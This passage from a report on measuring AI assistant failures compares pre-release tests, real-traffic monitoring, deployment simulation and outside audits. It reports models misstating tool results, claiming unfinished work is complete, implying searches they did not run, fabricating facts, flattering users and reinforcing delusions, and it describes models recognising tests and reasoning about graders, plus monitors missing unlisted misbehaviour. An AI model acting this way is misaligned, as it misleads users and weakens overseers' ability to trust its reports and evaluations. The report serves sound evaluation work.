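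Williams and colleagues found something similar when they compared ChatGPT traffic with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of replies that assisted with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use, but the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content, on which no model had failed any hard prompt, so the test could not show a rise or a fall. In the other ten cases, the test did predict a direction, and it was right in seven. The test is useful, but a developer that relied on it alone would often be wrong about whether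 a new model was an improvement.

These figures cover prohibited content, not factual errors. The closest factual example is GPT-5.5. Its results on user-flagged prompts and on representative prompts pointed in opposite directions, though false alarms by the grader may explain the difference.

The mix of conversations also changes over time. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test set that matched the traffic of early 2024 would have given such conversations too little weight by April 2025, even if its prompts were realistic. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from what users asked.

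The mismatch is most serious when a test set leaves out a situation altogether, because the model's score then stays the same however often it fails there. This happened with sycophancy in April 2025 and with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

### How rare failures escape

A test set with exactly the right mix can still be too small. Suppose a model gives a dangerous false answer in one of every 200,000 replies, and its developer tests 10,000 replies sampled from ordinary use. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

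1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of wrong answer once in every 200,000 replies. A developer who tested 10,000 replies before release would miss it about 19 times out of 20. After release, a billion replies would contain about 5,000 such answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one before release, the developer would need to test about 600,000 replies and recognise the failure.

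A test can therefore find no failures even if the model will produce many once deployed. If 10,000 sampled replies contain no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 3,300, the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence range. At that rate, a billion replies would contain about 300,000 failures.

Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose the old model fails five times per million replies on average, and the new one fails ten times. If the developer tests a million replies from each, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the new model will produce no more failures than the old one. The developer could then reasonably conclude that the new model is no worse, although its failure rate is twice as high.

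Rarity explains why tests miss some of these failures, but not all of them. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, so it can't have been rare. About one Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight. A test of 10,000 single questions might contain none, because the distortion usually grows over a conversation.

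### Do models behave differently when someone tests them?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. That may be false if the model recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. A monitor checked how often the model's chain of thought included reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work, which they call *metagaming*. The monitor also rated from 0 to 100 how much this reasoning affected the model's decisions. The table includes tests of *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its instructions or its overseers.

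| Source of the transcripts | Identified as tests | Contained metagaming | Average effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.89% | 0.84% | 0.53 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% | 50.5 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.03% | 72.7 |

Across all the tests in the study, including coding tests not shown here, the model identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or looking for help with school assignments.

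A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about the test while answering. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the maths and question-answering transcripts as tests, but it rarely thought about grading while working on those tasks, and the monitor found almost no effect on its decisions. In tests of scheming and reward hacking, it thought about grading in most cases. A high recognition rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test result is wrong.

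However, the chain of thought may not always reveal that a model is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often another developer's model mentions being in a test during tests and in real traffic. It warns that when a model doesn't mention a test, this isn't evidence that it is unaware of one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six open models. A simple statistical tool could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

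A newer model can also recognize tests more often while disclosing this less. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Experiments that change a prompt's framing give more direct evidence about behaviour, and the effect doesn't always make models look better in tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. When told that a grader would assess the reply, they complied with 13.2%, as expected if models behave better under observation. But when told that the situation was real, their compliance was slightly lower still,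 at 12.2%. Perhaps both statements just made the stakes seem higher.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like messages from real users. Across six models, deceptive replies fell by an average of about 25 percentage points, so the models looked less honest in the original test than in the realistic version. But the rewriting may also have changed the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, and a model that lies in character isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. In the new version, a user asked for advice on how to spread the rumours.

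### What test recognition means for factual errors

If a model never learned a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, recognizing that it is being tested can change only whether it guesses, searches, checks its work or abstains. If training has rewarded guesses on exam-style questions, the model may guess more in a test than it would with a user, and the test would then overstate its error rate in use. The test would understate that rate if the model is more careful when tested. None of these experiments measured which happens with ordinary factual questions.

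Failures that depend less on knowledge are more exposed to this problem. A coding agent that has skipped a check has the information it needs to report that honestly, and it might do so more often when its context suggests that someone will read the log. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, hiding the answer from the user made little difference, which is mildly reassuring about sycophancy.

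Nor does evaluation awareness explain the GPT-4o incident. A model can't behave well on a sycophancy test that its developer never runs.

### What happens when a person asks the questions

Most tests give the model a complete question and grade its reply. In real use, a person decides what to tell the assistant and what to do with the answer, and things can go wrong at both points.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and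 four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

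| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The people with an assistant did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times as high.

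In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario.

An even larger loss came when users chose their final answers. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but no more than about a third of users' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were right, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

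The figures suggest that many users came away without the right answer even after the assistant had given it, so a grader that checked only whether the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition would have marked many of these conversations as successes. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", and the models did also have that fault. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

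Scores on exam questions didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from a popular medical benchmark, covering the same conditions as the scenarios they gave people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

Simulated patients weren't a good substitute for real people either. They did better on average and varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. This is a reason to be cautious about other tests in which a language model plays the user, including SPINE's 25-exchange arguments and HALLUHARD's follow-up questions.

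The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether the people using them will get better results. The participants were also acting out a written case for a small payment. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The trial is therefore better evidence that a model's own score can't substitute for its users' results than it is of how large the gap between the two is today.

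Tests of single replies also can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation. Nina Vasan, a doctor whose Stanford lab helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told The New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. A test that scored one reply at a time would have shown the improvement but missed this problem.

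### What tests find better than real use does

Tests that use prompts chosen to target particular risks are good at finding rare dangers, though they are a poor guide to overall failure rates. Suppose questions about a particular combination of medicines make up one in 100,000 requests, and a model gets them dangerously wrong half the time. That is one failure in 200,000 replies, which a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss. Twenty questions written about that combination would produce about ten failures.

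Developers can also look for severe failures before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with difficult requests from real traffic and with *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The tests included high-severity scenarios where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Williams and colleagues consider such stress tests crucial even for developers that also replay many real conversations. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

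Some failures are common in real use but easier to detect in tests. Users rarely report wrong answers that sound right, but a test with a known answer catches them right away. A model's false claims about what it did are also easier to catch in tests such as OpenAI's questions about missing images, because the developer already knows what the model received.

Tests are also better for finding causes, because the researcher can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Huang and Zhang, for example, could remove a user's objection and replay the rest of the conversation.

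A test can show that a failure exists far more easily than it can rule one out. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

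## How do developers find and forecast failures in real traffic?

After release, a developer can look for failures in users' reactions and in the conversations themselves. Real conversations contain failures that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely include the correct answer, so someone still has to recognise each mistake.

### Ratings, error reports and A/B tests

ChatGPT and Claude let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and ChatGPT users can also flag factual errors. This feedback takes little effort to collect, and each report gives the developer a real example to investigate. But users don't report errors they don't notice, and they may not report many of those they do. If they reported only 2% of the errors they noticed, for example, the developer would receive no report of the other 98%.

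| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a factual error | 4% | 6% |
| Share of errors that users notice | 50% | 20% |
| Complaints per 100,000 replies | 40 | 24 |

Complaints fall by 40% even though errors become 50% more common, because the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. A developer who tracked only complaints would think the model had improved.

In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues studied, each user rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs down after 40 messages doesn't show which one was faulty. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so the rated conversations may not be typical. Ratings can also mislead, since users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave Claude more thumbs up than average.

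An A/B test avoids the problem of who chooses to respond, because the company assigns users to the old or new model at random. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups comes from the model. But the test shows only differences in what the company measures, and before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 OpenAI measured mainly what users liked. A company could instead run an automatic fact-checker on both groups' conversations and compare error rates, though some users would already have received the new model's errors by the time it had results.

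### Using models to search conversations

Developers use other models to analyze conversations because people can't read millions of them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user became frustrated or upset. The models then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change, explain what went wrong and group similar cases.

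In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and named a different earthquake. When the user questioned this several times, ChatGPT repeated the answer and denied that there was evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The reviewing model detected the error because the user's account conflicted with ChatGPT's sources.

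Sometimes only the user can reveal a failure. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, in wording that could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the code would have had trouble telling that it was wrong.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. This makes them a good place to look for examples, but a poor basis for counting failures. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and violations were twice as common there as elsewhere, searching those conversations would find at most

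(2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 95) = 9.5%

of the conversations with violations. The search would miss a user who happily accepts a wrong answer. Sheahan reports that the models found some faults that users seemed not to have noticed, but those users had become unhappy for some reason.

A grader can also search every conversation for a specified list of failures, whatever the user's mood, but it may underrate failures that aren't on the list. OpenAI tested this for GPT-5.5 with a monitor that reads its staff's coding sessions and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. When OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, 95% of the cases previously rated 3 still got at least a 2. But fewer than half got a 3 again, so most would probably not have reached a human reviewer. OpenAI is adding more checks for unusual cases with lower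 ratings.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find patterns that analysts didn't know to look for, without anyone having to read the conversations. Suppose a nurse at a named hospital asks Claude whether she qualifies for parental leave.

Clio first has a model answer set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with, while leaving out private details. One answer might be "explain the rules on parental leave". A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. Clio uses these numbers to group similar conversations. Another model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio then sorts thousands of these groups into broader categories, and an analyst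 can browse them on a map and colour them by, for example, how often Claude refused.

Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A final model then removes any summary that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the remaining groups contained private data.

The method costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It can also reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. For example, Anthropic used it to find many accounts generating search-engine keywords on the same topic, although each request looked harmless on its own.

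Sorting conversations by topic doesn't reveal which replies were false. If Claude gave 3,000 users the wrong rule on parental leave, the group's summary might just be "explain the rules on parental leave". To find the error, Anthropic would have to add a question about accuracy, and the model answering it would need to know or look up the correct rule. Sharma and colleagues did something similar for distorted beliefs. They took conversations their grader had rated and used Clio's method to group descriptions of what went wrong in them.

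Clio also misses rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a failure that appears in fewer than 50 of a million conversations could never form its own group. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

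Clio's privacy measures have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that provides one, partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. These keywords contain less detail than Clio's written summaries, so stronger privacy may make failures harder to diagnose.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

All these methods find failures after users have met them. *Deployment simulation* uses past conversations to predict how a new model will fail before its release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method in five steps:

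1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't already on the team's list.
4. **Forecast.** The team adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the graders' instructions and measures how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
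5. **Check.** After release, the same graders measure the rates in real conversations with the new model.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 six questions about a mortgage. The simulation keeps all six questions and the first five answers, and GPT-5.4 writes a new sixth answer.

The study covered 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Codex, other companies' software, business accounts, OpenAI employees and users who hadn't agreed to share their data. It also included only the slower reasoning models, so its rates don't describe everything ChatGPT's users saw.

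Replayed conversations do look realistic to a model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

### How good were the forecasts?

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving harmful content and nine involving conduct such as deception. It made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a true test. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April after improving the simulation. No one on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

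When the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's hard-prompt tests. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard-prompt tests nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

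That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

The team's own test against the assumption of no change also found no overall gain. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly, though not significantly, worse (p = 0.66). The first forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, didn't significantly beat either that assumption or the hard-prompt tests.

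The results for deception and users' wellbeing are the most relevant to misinformation.

| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claims unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
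| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but implies it searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation did best on the first row, where false claims about tools tripled and it predicted the new rate almost exactly. But assuming no change gave a closer forecast in six of the eight rows. The simulation's largest miss was on calculator hacking, where it forecast a sharp fall but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

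Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when behaviour changes substantially. Of the 11 GPT-5.4 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted eight more accurately than assuming no change did. However, selecting only rates that changed puts that assumption at a disadvantage, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change.

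A fairer test of the forecasts is what the developer would have learned from them in advance. Eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of these cases, the rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose, so the forecasts would have falsely reassured the developer.

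Comparing simulated rates for both the old and new models can avoid some of these mistakes, because a steady bias affects both rates. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a small improvement. Comparing GPT-5.4's forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 suggests a much larger improvement, but most of that difference came from the simulation. The comparisons behind the 12-out-of-13 result use simulated rates for both models.

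### Why forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate these two causes, the team also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations.

Suppose the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is 6 per 100,000, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the real rate is 30. The change in prompts accounts for a factor of 10/6, or about 1.7. The environment accounts for a factor of 30/10, or 3, because only the setting differs between the replay and real use. The full error is the product of the two, a factor of 5.

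The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. They also suggest using only the most recent conversations, to reduce the error from prompts changing over time.

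Replaying sessions that involve tools is harder. A model that searches the web may find different pages from those it would have found at the time. A coding agent may need files that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model invent realistic tool results. That model can use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services.

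The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model tried to pick the real version of each session over the simulated one. When the simulation used all four aids, the judge wrongly picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but a convincing tool result can still be wrong in a way that changes the coding model's next step.

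OpenAI still uses the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding tasks.

The search for unknown failures has had only one real success so far, which was finding calculator hacking, a fairly common failure in GPT-5.1. It found nothing new in real GPT-5.4 conversations, but the team designed that check only for failures that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. Even for those failures, the team had to assume that the search would catch any that appeared ten or more times. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

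### Ordinary factual errors are not on the list

None of the 20 categories measures ordinary factual error, including "fabricated facts", which the paper's appendix defines as presenting information as true when the model's chain of thought indicates that it isn't. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty and nothing in its reasoning suggests doubt, the reply doesn't count as fabricated.

The graders found fabricated facts in 0.27% of GPT-5.2's replies, while OpenAI's separate factuality check found a major error in 5.8%. The two checks used different samples and graders, but taking the first figure as ChatGPT's error rate would underestimate it about twentyfold. The first figure would also fall if a new model stopped expressing doubts in its reasoning, even if its answers were just as false.

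The study therefore doesn't show whether deployment simulation can forecast how often an assistant gets facts wrong. A new model could make twice as many honest mistakes without changing any of the 20 rates.

OpenAI could add a grader that checks facts, and major errors would be common enough to measure. If 5% of replies contained one, a random sample of 10,000 would give the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, apart from any mistakes by the grader. Timing would be harder to handle, because the correct answer can change before the replay. If a user asked in December who ran an agency, and the director resigned in February, a replay in March would have to set the date to December for the model, its search results and the grader.

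The list also has no category for abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Replaying real conversations could test this, since many contain objections, but the old model would have written the disputed answer. The new model might abandon that answer more readily than one of its own.

Like other tests of single replies, a replay also can't show how a false belief would grow over weeks of talking to the new model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and covered only the behaviours they tracked.

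### Replaying public conversations

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method works with public data. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

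Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. This makes them useful for rough comparisons but too unreliable for choosing between models that perform similarly.

WildChat is less useful for forecasting some of the failures that matter most to this report. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test with five models. They identified six categories as most relevant to work with tools, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims about tools or finished work. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses may explain much of that ratio, since the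 main paper reports an average error of only 2.5 times for its deception and other misconduct categories. Still, WildChat differs greatly from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for those misconduct categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty alone, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled, as expected when the evidence of doubt is mainly in the hidden reasoning.

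Public conversations also let researchers test different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

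## What can people outside the companies observe?

Researchers, journalists and regulators see the conversations they start themselves, those users choose to share, and those that cause enough trouble for someone to record. They can't draw a random sample of an assistant's conversations.

This selection can greatly distort a failure rate. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a serious error, and users are 20 times as likely to share those conversations as any others. Among the shared conversations, the share with a serious error would be

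(20 × 1) / (20 × 1 + 99) = 16.8%

If the faulty conversations were embarrassing and users shared them half as often as other conversations, the figure would be 0.5%. Nobody can calculate the true rate of 1% from either figure without knowing how users decide what to share.

| Source | What it contains | What is missing | Does it allow a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits through the public interface | Replies to questions the auditor chose | Real users' questions, and usually their chat history | Yes, for the auditor's questions |
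| Public chat datasets | Whole conversations on many topics | People who refuse publication, and newer models | Yes, for those users and that period |
| Donated logs | Long personal histories | People who don't donate, and chats that donors withhold | Only for donors who give complete histories |
| Incident databases | Failures that someone noticed and reported | Unnoticed failures, and all the uses that went well | No |
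| Shared screenshots | One striking exchange | Earlier messages, settings and ordinary replies | No |
| Court records | Errors and disputes that reached a court | Errors nobody caught, and disputes that settled | Not from decisions alone |

### Conversations that users share

Public datasets such as WildChat, which OpenAI used in its replay experiments, let anyone recheck a result, but their conversations are now two or three years old. Donated logs can be more recent and much longer. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. The donors obtained them under the GDPR, the European privacy law that entitles people to a copy of the data companies hold on them, so the researchers didn't need OpenAI's cooperation. Conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other chat datasets, so the collection is more useful for studying errors that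 build up gradually.

The donors may not be typical users, since 60% of them preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. But a complete history also includes the replies that went well, so researchers can at least calculate how often the donors' replies went wrong.

Outsiders can't estimate how often a behavior occurs from conversations that people chose to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and acknowledges that users selected them. After the researchers removed role-play and very short conversations, 145 remained. The transcripts also don't record how users or the companies had set up each character, so a strange reply may have been what the user asked for. The logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm are even more selective.

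Screenshots can alert a developer to a new failure within hours, but they are the weakest evidence of its cause. An assistant that appears to endorse an absurd claim may be playing a character that the user assigned it ten messages earlier.

### Testing ChatGPT through its own website

Auditors write their own prompts, so they don't depend on what users share. Most send them through a developers' API, because it lets a program run thousands of conversations cheaply. Ordinary users reach the model through a website or app, where the company may add a different system prompt, safety filters, memory and a router.

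*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 14 opening messages from an existing test, SpiralBench. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four were open-ended explorations of subjects such as the brain's magnetic fields. In one of the 14, the user has slept two hours, believes lifts are stopping at the floors he thinks of, and wants a plan for the day.

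Kimi K2, an openly available model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but wasn't supposed to start it. The team ran all 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the ChatGPT website, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, research assistants pasted in every message by hand, using paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next.

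Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing to a safer subject and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and added the ratings for each behaviour, so a reply with one strong and one mild instance of sycophancy would score 4 for it. The table gives average scores per reply.

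| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, where its score for referring users to help was 40 times as high. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, but that difference could be chance. Its gap in harmful behaviour is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if we treat the two sets of conversations as independent. For GPT-4o, the gap is 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.

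On the website, GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's, so users did get a better model. GPT-5 still scored higher for sycophancy than for pushback. Kirgis and colleagues describe its sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but a strong instance can count for up to three points, so there may have been far fewer instances than that.

Averages also hid a difference in timing. On the website, the two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation went on. A user who is sinking further into a delusion needs referrals to become more frequent, as GPT-5's did.

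The graders often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours and 0.09 for harmful advice. GPT-5 also graded the replies, and its scores matched each grader's more closely than the graders' scores matched each other. The main findings were the same whichever grader the team used, but the scores for single behaviours are rough. The simulated user is another weakness. It once claimed to be in an ambulance and kept chatting, and the team didn't calibrate it against real conversations.

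### One endpoint, two months apart

SpiralBench tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, but GPT-5 went from showing roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour to showing roughly ten times as much protective behaviour as harmful. GPT-5 itself graded both rounds. When humans graded the October round, protective behaviour was ahead by a factor of only 2.6, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

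According to OpenAI's documentation, this *endpoint*, the address a program sends its requests to, points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. An update to the model is therefore the obvious explanation, and GPT-4o's steady scores make a change in the test less likely. The reversal may well have been an intended improvement. But the endpoint's name stayed the same, and a researcher who tested it in August and published in October would have described behaviour it no longer showed.

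API studies can still compare models under identical conditions or isolate the effect of a single objection, but they are much less reliable as estimates of what users experience. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API but 3.3 times on the website, so an API study would have made the improvement look twice as large. No standard correction would fix this, because the API made one model look worse and the other, if anything, slightly better. OpenAI's complaint that Full Fact had tested an API instead of ChatGPT was therefore reasonable, although it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have done better.

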